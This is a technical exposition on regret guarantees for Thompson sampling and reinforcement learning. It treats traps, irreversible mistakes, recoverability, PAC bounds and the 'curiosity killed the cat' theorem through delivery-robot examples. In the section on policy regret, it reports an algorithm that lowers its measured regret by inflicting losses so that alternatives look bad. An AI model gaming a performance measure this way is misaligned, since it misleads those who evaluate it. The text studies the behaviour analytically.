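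A rival model that underestimates the danger by more takes fewer shortcuts to refute. If it puts the collision rate at one in a million, each collision counts for 6.9 units against it, and the robot needs about 2,300 shortcuts and two or three collisions to refute it. The robot still needs some collisions, because a safe trip never counts against a model that underestimates the risk.

This kind of error is typical of the logarithmic term. A confusing model correctly predicts the results of the optimal policy, so it can recommend a different policy only by overrating that policy. If it does so because it underrates an accident risk, and nothing else distinguishes it from the true model, the agent has to learn from accidents. At the lower levels of evidence that Balsubramani measured, the robot would still have four to eight collisions. The calculation also assumes the robot can keep driving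 after each collision, so it does not apply to a hazard the agent can observe only once.

None of these figures depends on how bad a collision is. Suppose a shortcut saves 1 unit compared with the usual route, and a collision loses 2,000 units. At the true collision rate, the shortcut's average net loss is 1 unit per trip, or 8 units if a collision loses 9,000. The divergence is 0.0014 in both cases, so the robot needs the same 9,800 shortcuts, but the total loss is eight times as large in the second case.

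Severity affects C only by determining which policy is optimal under each model. If the harm from a collision exceeds 10,000 units, the usual route is better than the shortcut even at the rival model's rate of one collision in 10,000, so the robot no longer needs to rule out that model. Below that threshold, C measures what the agent must give up to get evidence, with no term for the harm it does while collecting it.

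### When safe data reveal a danger

The robot could avoid most of these collisions if it could learn about the car park from its usual route. This requires a safe policy to yield evidence, measured by the marginal KL divergence, against every model under which the dangerous action is optimal.

Suppose both routes depend on the same obstacle sensor. With a poor sensor, the robot makes an emergency stop on 10% of its usual trips and collides on one shortcut trip in 1,000. With a good sensor, the figures are 5% and one in 10,000. If the sensor is poor, each usual trip yields about 0.02 units of evidence against the optimistic model, so about 670 trips provide the 13.8 units. The usual route is the optimal policy, so the logarithmic term disappears.

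Thompson sampling acts before it has this evidence. If the prior gives each model a probability of one half, the robot has an even chance of taking the shortcut on its first trip. If it draws a new model before every trip, it will typically take the shortcut dozens of times before the emergency stops have made the optimistic model unlikely. At one collision per 1,000 shortcuts, most runs would have no collisions, a large improvement on ten. But the number of wrong actions is only bounded, not zero. To avoid them all, a designer would have to keep the robot on its usual route until there was enough evidence.

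The improvement also depends entirely on the assumed link between the two routes. Suppose the prior also includes a third model, in which the sensor is poor but the car park is so quiet that the collision rate is still one in 10,000. This is a confusing model, because it predicts the same 10% rate of emergency stops as the true one, but the shortcut is the better choice under it. With this model included, the robot is back to 9,800 shortcuts and ten collisions. The robot can learn of a danger from safe data only if the prior excludes such models or gives them so little probability that the robot is unlikely to draw them. The designer has to choose the prior, and no number of trips on the usual route can show whether that choice was right.

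## Irreversible mistakes and the recurrence assumption

The delivery robot learned the true risk of its shortcut from about ten collisions, which was possible only because it could keep driving after each one. Some actions allow no second attempt, so an agent that takes one learns the truth immediately but too late to use it.

### Traps and reachability

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time. The queue's hypothetical third setting, which may burn out the hardware, could lead to a trap. A burnt-out server clears no packets, so the buffer fills up and the controller loses 50 units per step. The best long-run average the controller can attain drops from about 102 to −50, so its regret grows by about 152 units per step from then on, however well it behaves.

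Write g*(s) for the best long-run average reward attainable from state s. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give the classical equation for it:

g*(s) = max over actions a of Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) × g*(s′).

The best action does not lower, in expectation, the average that the agent can still attain. Any action that is not optimal by this measure lowers that expected average permanently. Suppose each use of the third setting burns out the hardware with probability 0.01. One use then reduces the expected attainable average from 102.1 to 0.99 × 102.1 + 0.01 × (−50), or about 100.6, an expected loss of about 1.5 units in every later step.

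If g*, the optimal long-run average reward, is the same in every state, every action satisfies the equation and the environment has no traps. A finite one-off loss, such as 9,000 units from a collision, does not change g* because it disappears from a long-run average. The equation therefore does not account for such losses, and traps are only one kind of irreversible harm.

Whether an MDP can contain a trap depends on which states the agent can reach from each state. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) defines the first four classes in this table, and Yu and Heidt study the general case in the last row.

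| Class | Definition | Traps |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy leads from every state to every other | None |
| Unichain | Every policy settles into a single set of states, perhaps after passing through others | None |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from one to the other | None |
| Weakly communicating | Communicating, except for some states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does | None |
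| General (multichain) | A policy may settle in any of several separate sets of states | Possible |

The queue with slow and fast service is ergodic, because the number of waiting packets can rise and fall under any policy. The third setting makes the queue multichain. Yu and Heidt give the examples of a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up and one that takes a risky route that damages its components. They consider essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions to be multichain.

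An irreversible move is harmless if the agent can do at least as well afterwards. In an example from Bartlett and Tewari, an agent in one state earns slightly less than 1 per step and can try to move to a second state, where it earns 1 per step forever and can never go back. This MDP is multichain by the strict definition, because the agent could stay in the first state forever. But the best attainable average reward is 1 per step from both states, so neither is a trap.

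### How the theorem's assumptions exclude traps

Under the recurrence assumption, every policy that the agent might draw leads back to the start state in the real environment. From any state it reaches under one of these policies, the agent can follow the same policy back to the start, switch to the optimal policy and earn the full optimal average, so it can never enter a trap. Theorem 1's limit on the number of wrong actions therefore applies to agents that cannot make this kind of irreversible mistake.

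An ergodic environment satisfies the recurrence assumption, but an environment with traps can too, because the assumption covers only the policies that the agent might draw. For example, a robot can work beside a staircase if the optimal policy under every model in its prior stays away from the stairs. The robot's safety then comes from the prior and is assumed by the theorem, not proved. To check the assumption, a designer would have to know how each candidate policy behaves in the real environment, which is what the agent is supposed to learn.

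An environment without traps can also violate the recurrence assumption. Suppose a robot can wait for jobs at its depot, where one arrives in 50% of steps, or at a station, where one arrives in 10%. One candidate model puts the station's rate at 90%. If the robot draws this model, it drives to the station and waits there. Its observations soon refute the model, but in Gopalan and Mannor's algorithm the robot draws a new model only when it returns to the depot, and its current policy keeps it at the station. It therefore averages 0.4 fewer jobs per step than it would at the depot, although it could drive back at any time.

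Leike and colleagues use a weaker condition called recoverability. Suppose an agent behaves as badly as possible until time t and then switches to the optimal policy. The environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the value the agent can still obtain approaches the value available to an agent that behaved optimally from the start. Only the optimal policy has to be able to recover, whereas Gopalan and Mannor need every mistaken policy to return by itself. Leike and colleagues' version of Thompson sampling draws a new model after a set number of steps, so the robot would eventually leave the station. They prove that its regret grows more slowly than T in recoverable environments, under some conditions on how the agent discounts future rewards, but they give no rate.

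The assumption of bounded likelihood ratios rules out any candidate model that excludes a transition that can really happen or allows one that cannot. All the candidates therefore share the same transition graph, the map of which states can follow which under each action. The agent knows from the start which transitions cannot be undone, including any that lead into traps, and has to learn only how likely each transition is.

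In the queue, every candidate model would have to give the third setting some chance of burning out the hardware. Even one in a billion per use is enough to deter an agent that maximizes the long-run average. A policy that uses the setting whenever the queue is in a certain state will eventually burn out the hardware, so its long-run average is −50 under every candidate model.

Yu and Heidt's algorithms need the same knowledge. Yu and Heidt describe them as the first for general multichain MDPs that need essentially no model and do not approximate the problem by discounting future rewards, but the algorithms take the transition graph as an input. They use it to divide the states into regions within which the agent can move freely, learn the best average reward in each region, and determine whether to stay there or leave. Yu and Heidt note that one continuous run may not produce data from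 every relevant region, so learning may need several runs. They also suggest that an agent could in principle learn the graph by exploring, but a single agent without a simulator may have to go through a one-way passage to explore it.

### A trap and a rival with a prior of one in a thousand

Suppose an agent has two actions and two candidate models of its environment. Under both models, action a pays 1 and returns the agent to the start. Under the true model, action b leads to a state that pays 0 forever. Under the rival model, b pays 2 and returns the agent to the start. The prior gives the true model a probability of 0.999 and the rival 0.001.

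Under the true model, the optimal policy is to take a every time. Taking a produces no evidence, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities where they were. In each epoch, the agent draws the rival with probability 0.001 and takes b. The probability that it has entered the trap by epoch k is

1 − 0.999^k,

which is 63% by epoch 1,000 and 99% by epoch 5,000. In the long run it is certain to enter.

A better prior only delays this:

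| Prior probability of the rival | Epochs until the chance of entry reaches 1% | 63% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 10 million | 46 million |

Entering the trap rules out the rival. If the trap offers only one action, the agent can make no further mistakes, so its count of suboptimal actions stays at 1. This fits the form B + C log T with B = 1 and C = 0. Yet over a million steps, the agent collects about 1,000 units on average and forgoes about 999,000.

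Theorem 1 does not cover the example because two of its assumptions fail. The agent never returns to the start under the rival's policy, and the rival assigns zero probability to a transition that does happen. The prior is not the cause, since it easily meets the grain-of-truth assumption and the posterior probability of the right policy never falls below 0.999.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, gives a more general formula. If ε_t is the chance of entering an irreversible state at step t, the chance of having avoided one for T steps is the product

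(1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2) … (1 − ε_T).

*REVERSAL-BENCH* concludes that agents without resets inevitably enter an irreversible state if they cannot completely avoid such hazards. That is true when ε_t is constant, as in the example above, but not in general. If ε_t is 1/t² from the second step on, the agent has probability 1/2 of never entering an irreversible state.

A logarithmic number of mistakes is too many when each mistake is fatal. If the chance of a wrong action at step t is 1/t, the expected number of wrong actions grows like log T. If every wrong action is also fatal, the probability of surviving from step 2 through step T is the product of the terms (1 − 1/t), which is exactly 1/T. The agent then has a one in a million chance of surviving a million steps.

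By contrast, an agent that maximizes expected reward under the same beliefs never tries b if it has a long future ahead. Action a gives a reward of 1 per step. Trying b gives a 0.1% chance of 2 per step and a 99.9% chance of nothing, which averages 0.002 per step. The agent would try b only if it thought the chance of 2 per step was more than one half.

Such an agent is safe if the model it favours is true. If the rival model is true, the agent forgoes 1 unit per step forever and never finds out, because *a* gives it no information about *b*. Its regret is therefore also linear. Averaged over the prior, it loses about 1,000 units in a million steps, whereas Thompson sampling loses about 998,000. The episodic bounds on Bayesian regret avoid this problem because the agent leaves the trap at the end of each episode.

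Thompson sampling can lose reward by testing remote possibilities even where there are no traps. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with one action known to give a reward slightly below 1 and n others, of which one gives 1 and the rest give 0. With n = 1,000 and a known reward of 0.999, an agent that maximizes expected reward over 1,000 steps keeps taking the known action and loses 1 unit of reward in total. Thompson sampling tries the unknown actions one after another until it finds the best, and loses about 500.

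This persistence allows Thompson sampling to become asymptotically optimal, meaning its expected future reward approaches the best still attainable from the agent's current situation. Agents that maximize expected reward under their prior are not guaranteed to have this property. Leike and colleagues prove it for Thompson sampling without assuming recoverability, but they advise interpreting the result cautiously. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain a high reward. Once the agent is caught in one, even behaviour that earns very little counts as optimal if nothing better is still attainable.

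### Two environments that look the same until it is too late

No other learning algorithm can solve the problem in general. Kosoy shows this with two environments. In one, action a yields a reward of 1 per step, and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, a and b are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

Before its first action, the agent has the same information in both environments, so it must choose b with the same probability p in both. In the first environment, it enters the trap immediately with probability p, so its expected regret is at least pT. In the mirror image, its expected regret is at least (1 − p)T. These bounds add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Over a million steps, every agent therefore loses at least 500,000 units on average in one of the two environments. More computing power would not help, because the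 agent has no data that distinguish the environments.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that ignores an untried action may miss the high reward, but if it tries the action, it may be stuck with the low one.

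Prior knowledge reduces regret, but regret still grows linearly with T. Suppose the designer is 99.9% sure that b is the dangerous action. The agent's best choice is then a, and its regret, averaged over the two environments, is 0.001T. This is much less than T/2, and no algorithm with the same knowledge can do better.

The argument assumes that both environments are possible and that the agent cannot tell them apart before it acts. The problem disappears if the designer can rule out one of them, or if the agent can learn of the danger from harmless observations, as when emergency stops on the robot's usual route show that its obstacle sensor is poor.

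Kosoy concludes that prior knowledge is necessary, but does not consider this a very strong requirement, because for any task that a person can do, someone already has the knowledge, and the difficulty is passing it on to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues find two alternatives in the literature to the usual assumption that the agent can make up for every error. Some researchers give the agent enough knowledge to avoid catastrophe, such as the exact safety constraint, and a few let it ask a mentor for help.

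### Regret bounds when some states are unreachable

Bartlett and Tewari similarly conclude that no regret guarantee is possible in a general MDP unless the criterion is changed, because the agent might start in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. They therefore restrict their analysis to weakly communicating MDPs, which they describe as the most general class.

With S states, A actions and T time steps, their regret bound is of the order of HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. H is an upper limit on the span, the largest difference in expected total reward between two starting states. In effect, the span is the most reward an agent can expect to lose through a single mistake that it can recover from. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most the one-way diameter, which is the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to reach the best state from the worst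 starting point. The bound can therefore grow without limit as recovery takes longer.

The algorithm needs H as an input. Bartlett and Tewari also proposed a version that does not, but Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, found a sign error in its proof and could not repair it.

Fruit and colleagues studied problems whose state space includes states the agent can never reach. In a standard taxi simulation, the state combines the positions of the taxi and the passenger with the destination, and 100 of the 500 combinations are unreachable. Optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 assume that an unseen state might give the maximum reward, so they keep trying to reach it. In the taxi simulation, UCRL2's regret grew linearly. Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, treats a transition to an unseen state as impossible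 once it has tried the relevant action often enough without observing that transition, and reconsiders from time to time. Its regret grows with √T, after an initial period in which it may be linear.

"Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes" presents TUCRL as able to explore efficiently in any finite MDP, but it also assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. This assumption rules out traps, so the guarantee does not cover states that the agent can enter but not leave. "Non-communicating" in the title refers to states that the agent cannot reach.

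Even with this assumption, they prove that achieving logarithmic regret requires a large sacrifice. Their example has two states. In the poorer state, the agent can either take a reward of 1/2 per step or get nothing and try a passage to the richer state, where the reward is 1 per step. Each attempt opens the passage with probability ε. If ε is zero, the passage does not exist and every attempt wastes a step.

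An algorithm that has logarithmic regret when no passage exists can make only about log T attempts to find one. If a passage exists but takes D attempts on average to find, the algorithm is likely to miss it until log T is about as large as D. Its regret is linear until then, for roughly e^D steps, which is nearly 500 million for D = 20 and about 5 × 10^21 for D = 50. No algorithm can avoid this trade-off without prior knowledge. Fruit and colleagues argue that an efficient algorithm should give up the logarithmic rate, as TUCRL does.

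Gopalan and Mannor nevertheless obtain a logarithmic bound because they assume bounded likelihood ratios. A prior that includes both ε = 0 and ε > 0 violates this assumption, so their agent knows from the start whether the passage exists.

### A trap that takes a million steps to escape

Theorem 1 does apply to a state that the agent can leave, however long that takes. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent at the start. Action b gives a single reward of 4 and moves the agent to a waiting state, where it receives no reward and has no choice of action. The true probability of returning to the start is one in a million per step. Under a rival model, again with a prior of 0.001, it is 0.9.

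Under the rival model, b earns 4 units about every 2.1 steps, or 1.9 per step, so it looks better than a. In reality, b earns almost nothing. All five assumptions hold. The agent always returns to the start eventually, both models allow the same transitions, and a is the only optimal action at the start. The remaining assumptions hold because the list of models is finite and the prior gives the true model positive probability.

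As in the permanent trap, the agent has a 63% chance of taking b within its first 1,000 draws. In the waiting state, every step without a return is ten times as likely under the true model as under the rival, so after six steps the evidence against the rival is a million to one. But a single wrong action still keeps the agent there for about a million steps and loses it about a million units.

The information constant C shows no sign of this. It depends on the evidence per step under the mistaken policy, which is about 2.3 units for any long escape time:

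| Average escape time (steps) | C | Loss from taking b once | Chance of still waiting after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | about 1,000 | practically 0% |
| 1 million | 0.43 | about 1 million | 90% |
| 1 billion | 0.43 | about 1 billion | 99.99% |
| Never returns | Theorem 1 does not apply | grows forever | 100% |

The escape time affects the theorem's other constants. In Gopalan and Mannor's proof, the probability that an epoch lasts longer than v steps is at most 2 × 2^(−v/(2τ)), where τ is the longest average time the agent needs to return to the start. If τ is one million, this inequality guarantees only that an epoch will last at most 20 million steps with a probability of at least 99.8%. The proof uses the inequality to bound how far the agent's data can stray from their long-run averages, and the resulting error terms affect B and T0. The theorem remains true for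 an escape time of a billion steps, but it may give no useful limit within the system's lifetime. In a deployment of 100,000 steps, an agent that enters the million-step trap will probably still be there when the deployment ends.

Other guarantees for Thompson sampling without resets have the same weakness. The regret bound of Ouyang and colleagues grows in proportion to the largest span of any model in the prior. Fruit and colleagues consider two states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1, and a probability θ of switching between them at each step, which gives a span of 1/(2θ). A prior that covers all positive values of θ includes models in which switching takes arbitrarily long on average, so the largest span is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Fruit and colleagues expect the same problem with most continuous priors used in practice, and conjecture that the proof needs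 major changes in such cases.

A finite list of models avoids the problem, and so does a prior that excludes very small transition probabilities. Gopalan and Mannor use such a prior in their two-state example, excluding all switching probabilities below some value v. The agent then needs at most 1/v steps on average to change state, or 1,000 steps if v is 0.001. This limit holds only if the designer was right to exclude smaller probabilities.

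## What the agent is compared with after a mistake

Bartlett and Tewari concluded that regret guarantees are impossible in a general MDP unless the criterion changes. One common change is to compare the agent with the optimal policy starting from the agent's current state. An agent that has made an irreversible mistake can then have low regret, because even the optimal policy could do no better from that state.

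### One crash, three references

Suppose a delivery vehicle earns 1 unit per step on a safe road. On step 1,501 it tries a mountain road, crashes and earns nothing from then on. It makes no other mistakes.

The strictest comparison is with the optimal policy run from the first step. Over a million steps, this policy earns a million units and the vehicle earns 1,500, so the vehicle's regret is 998,500. Kosoy uses this comparison to show that every agent has linear regret in one of two mirror-image environments.

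Researchers who work with discounted rewards often start the optimal policy from the agent's current state instead. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay. Write V*(s) for the expected discounted reward of the optimal policy from state s, and V_t^π(s) for that of the agent's own behaviour from step t onwards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) then defines regret as

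Regret(T) = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − V_t^π(s_t)].

While the vehicle is intact, V* is 100. If the vehicle is bound to crash on step 1,501, the value of its own behaviour at that step is zero, so the gap is 100. The gap is 99 one step earlier and about 98 two steps earlier, and it keeps shrinking by about 1% with each step further back. These gaps add up to about 10,000. After the crash both values are zero, so the regret stops growing.

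A third approach divides time into episodes. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds up, over all episodes, what the agent loses by following its own policy instead of the optimal one. If an episode is a day of 1,000 steps and each day starts with a working vehicle at the depot, the agent loses the remaining 500 steps of the second day because of the crash.

| Reference | Regret after 1 million steps | Regret after 1 billion steps |
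|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy from the beginning | 998,500 | 999,998,500 |
| Optimal policy from the current state | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Optimal policy in each 1,000-step episode | 500 | 500 |

The figure of 10,000 is a sum of overlapping discounted values, so only its growth can be compared with the other rows. The episodic figure leaves out the price of the replacement vehicle unless the designer includes it in the reward. Leaving it out makes sense in a simulator, where a reset is free.

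If regret compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, a guarantee needs no assumption about which states the agent can reach. The regret bound in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* grows with √T in any finite MDP, with or without traps. The paper acknowledges that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and get stuck there, and calls this a fundamental limitation of the setting. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) even lets an adversary choose the initial state. Plaut and colleagues describe this approach as defining regret relative to prior errors, and group it with resets and communicating MDPs as ways of assuming that the agent can recover from every error.

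Gopalan and Mannor's two theorems compare the agent with different benchmarks. Theorem 1 compares each action with the optimal one in the agent's current state, so the crash would count as a single wrong action. Theorem 2 compares the agent's total reward with the optimal average over the whole run, so it would also count all the reward the vehicle missed after the crash. The recurrence assumption keeps the two measures close.

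### Counting poor steps

Another common guarantee, called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, limits the number of steps on which the agent behaves poorly. An algorithm has sample complexity C(ε, δ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its behaviour is worse than optimal by more than ε on at most C(ε, δ) steps. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first such bounds for MDPs.

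This count also compares the agent with an optimal policy that starts from the agent's current state. With ε = 1, the vehicle has 459 poor steps: the crash and the 458 steps leading up to it. None of the 998,499 steps it then spends in a ditch counts as poor.

PAC bounds can therefore be independent of how long the agent runs. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, cites a bound for discounted MDPs of the order of

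N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(1/δ),

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of transitions that have positive probability. Time does not appear in the formula. In this respect the bound is stronger than a logarithmic one, but it is no better at limiting irreversible loss.

### Regret with the agent's past held fixed

The same problem arises in online learning, a neighbouring field that often models the environment as an adversary. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) considers an adversary that sets a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, based on everything the agent has done so far. Standard regret compares the agent's loss at each step with the loss it would have had at that step if it had taken some fixed action after the same earlier actions. The paper instead proposes policy regret, which compares the agent's total loss with the total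 it would have had by taking that fixed action from the beginning.

If the vehicle loses 1 unit on every step without a delivery, its standard regret is 1, because the safe road would have been better on step 1,501 but after that every action loses the same amount. The vehicle's policy regret is 998,500.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every such adversary. In their proof, the losses depend only on the agent's first action. If that action is y, the loss is 1 on every later step, and otherwise it is 0. An agent that chooses y first with probability p has policy regret of about pT. With two actions, the adversary can set y to whichever action the agent is more likely to choose first, so the policy regret is at least about half a million over a million steps, while the standard regret is zero.

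An algorithm could even reduce its standard regret by doing harm. Arora and colleagues describe such an algorithm as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose one action always leads the adversary to impose the maximum loss on every action in the next step. An agent that keeps repeating it has almost no regret, because after the first step every alternative has the same loss.

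Policy regret can grow more slowly than T if the adversary's losses depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues' method runs any standard algorithm but repeats each action it chooses for a block of steps. Earlier blocks can affect only the first m steps of the current one, and after that the losses are the same as if the agent had always taken this action. If the standard algorithm has regret of order √T, the method has policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and 10,000. Arora and colleagues note that limiting the adversary's memory plays much the same role as assuming that an agent can recover quickly from mistakes. For the vehicle, no finite m is large enough, because the crash affects every later step.

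### Thompson sampling in general environments

The central theorem of Leike and colleagues uses the agent's current situation as its reference. The environment need not be an MDP, so what happens next may depend on the whole history. The theorem requires only that the true environment belong to a countable class (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and that the prior give every member a positive probability. Let h_t be the history before step t, and let V be the expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In every environment μ of the class, Thompson sampling satisfies

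E[V*(h_t) − V^TS(h_t)] → 0 as t → ∞.

The expectation averages over runs of the agent in μ. This is called asymptotic optimality in mean.

Leike explains the idea by sorting the models that the agent might draw into three groups:

- Models whose optimal policy is also nearly optimal in reality do no harm.
- Models that promise too much lead the agent to policies that earn less than predicted, which is evidence against them.
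- Models that promise too little may predict correctly what happens under their own policies. But when the agent draws a good model, it earns more than they said was possible.

The true environment always retains some probability, so the agent keeps sampling good models and eventually rules out the misleading ones. This argument can be made rigorous for deterministic environments, but the general proof uses different methods.

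Traps are still possible here, because both values start from h_t. In the earlier example, the prior gave a probability of 0.001 to a rival model that recommended a fatal action. Until the agent enters the trap, the gap at each new draw is at least 0.001, because the agent has a 0.1% chance of losing everything on that draw, and after it enters, the gap is zero. The average gap across runs therefore converges to zero only because fewer and fewer runs remain outside the trap.

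Convergence in mean also allows an agent to make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as their probability tends to zero. Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality either. The earlier agent that takes the bad action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has logarithmic regret, but the gap at those steps never shrinks.

### What recoverability adds

Leike and colleagues' second result concerns regret against an agent that has followed the optimal policy from the beginning. A learning agent can do worse than this reference at a late step because it is in a worse position or because it makes poor use of the position it has. For the vehicle at step 2,000, the whole shortfall comes from its position.

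Asymptotic optimality removes the loss from poor use. To remove the loss from a bad position, Leike and colleagues need the recoverability condition introduced earlier, under which even the worst behaviour up to step t hardly affects the agent's prospects once t is large. In symbols, where the expectations are over histories produced by the optimal policy π* and by an arbitrary policy π,

sup_π | E^π*[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)] | → 0 as t → ∞.

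Under this condition and some others on discounting, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than T. The two theorems are consistent because one concerns only how well the agent acts from its current position, while the other also takes into account the actions that led there.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose a robot can always drive back to its depot in 20 steps but earns nothing on the way. With a fixed discount factor of 0.99, the value at the start of the drive is 18% lower than the value at the depot, however late in the run the drive happens. This difference does not tend to zero, so the environment is not recoverable in this sense, even though it has no trap.

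The agent has to look further ahead as time passes. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the reward at step t has weight e^(−√t)/√t. The same drive then loses the agent about 61% of the value at step 100 but only 1% at step one million. Every weakly communicating MDP with finitely many states is recoverable if the agent's horizon grows without limit. The regret theorem also requires the horizon to grow more slowly than t, because otherwise the agent could spend a fixed share of its lifetime on a single exploratory plan.

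Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have linear regret. Suppose one road gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, while another gives 1 per step for 100 steps and then nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the normalized discounted value is 0.5 for the first road and 0.63 for the second, so the discounted optimal policy takes the second. After a million steps, it has collected a total reward of 100 instead of 500,000. This loss comes entirely from the objective the agent's designer chose.

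### The theorem that curiosity kills or incapacitates

Asymptotic optimality only requires an agent to eventually do as well as its situation allows, which is a much weaker requirement than low regret from the beginning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this requirement is dangerous. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that meets it will be destroyed or incapacitated.

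The theorem requires the agent to become optimal in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. Such an environment can change its behaviour at any time and need never return to an earlier state. In the main version of the theorem, the agent must be strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between the optimal value V* and the agent's own value tends to zero with probability 1.

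They also assume that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning that no behaviour can bring the agent's value arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1 as time goes on. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not on nearly every step within its horizon.

Together, these assumptions force the agent to keep trying everything. Suppose the vehicle has tried the mountain road nine times and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The vehicle's experience so far is the same in both, so it would never make the tenth attempt there either. Its value would stay well below the optimum, because the maximum reward would always be one action away. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must therefore make the tenth attempt. The same reasoning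 applies to every later attempt, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to plans of any fixed length.

Suppose each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the vehicle. The chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is then at most 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The theorem generalizes this to any event, which with probability 1 either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would have at least some fixed positive probability of causing the event within a set number of steps.

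The agent's destruction is one such event. If it becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never could destroy itself, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its capacity before it became unable to destroy itself. This half of the conclusion is less convincing than the other, because if the owner closes the mountain road, the vehicle may lose its only way to crash and still make all its deliveries.

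The theorem also gives no time limit. Under the theorem, the agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, but this might take far longer than any deployment.

### Does the theorem cover Thompson sampling?

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues show this with an example in which a path may open at an unknown time and then gives high reward. If the path never opens, Thompson sampling keeps checking it forever, and each check puts it behind the optimal policy by an amount that does not shrink over time.

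Cohen and colleagues therefore rely on a second version for Thompson sampling. It requires only weak asymptotic optimality, meaning that the gap averaged over time tends to zero with probability 1. It also reaches a weaker conclusion, that an event must happen or become inaccessible regularly, where "regularly" refers to situations that make up a positive share of all steps.

Cohen and colleagues cite Leike and colleagues for the claim that Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues proved that it is asymptotically optimal in mean, which neither implies nor follows from weak asymptotic optimality, and they explicitly left the weak version open.

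The second problem is in the proof, which shows that a weakly optimal agent cannot keep passing up a single promising action in a situation that recurs regularly. But if a plan takes two actions, the agent can take the second only after the first, and it may take the first more and more rarely. Missed chances to complete the plan could then be too rare to affect the average gap. The proof assumes they cannot happen, so it does not establish the result for dangers that take several consecutive actions to reach.

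When a danger is always one action away, a direct argument avoids both problems. The imagined environment, in which the next attempt leads to paradise, is a confusing model, so its posterior probability relative to the true environment does not fall until the agent makes the attempt. The true environment's probability does not tend to zero, so Thompson sampling keeps drawing the imagined environment until the agent makes the attempt. The attempt refutes that model, but the class still contains another in which paradise takes one more attempt. Cohen and colleagues likewise state that Thompson sampling tries everything, even where their assumption about heaven fails.

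### Narrower classes and stronger priors

The argument depends on models in which a disastrous action suddenly becomes very good after some number of attempts. A class of MDPs with a fixed set of states excludes most of these models, because an MDP's transition probabilities do not depend on how often the agent has tried an action. Cohen and colleagues chose a broader class because the real world is not a small, fully observable MDP, and they wanted their result to apply to advanced agents.

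But a small class can still be unsafe. The class in the earlier trap example contained only two models, both MDPs, and Thompson sampling was still certain to enter the trap in the long run. To be safe, the class has to exclude every confusing model that recommends the fatal action. If the designer believes that the mountain road is never the better route and leaves out all models in which it is, the vehicle can become optimal in every remaining environment without leaving the safe road. As with the delivery robot's shortcut, safe trips could never reveal that the designer was wrong.

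As in the trap example, a strong prior that still gives these models some probability only delays the outcome for Thompson sampling. Leike and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the designer adds the prior-weighted mixture of all the models to the class. The mixture's posterior probability equals its prior probability, whatever the agent observes. With a prior of 0.99999 on the mixture, the agent maximizes expected reward under its overall beliefs in all but one in 100,000 draws. The remaining draws still include the models that predict paradise.

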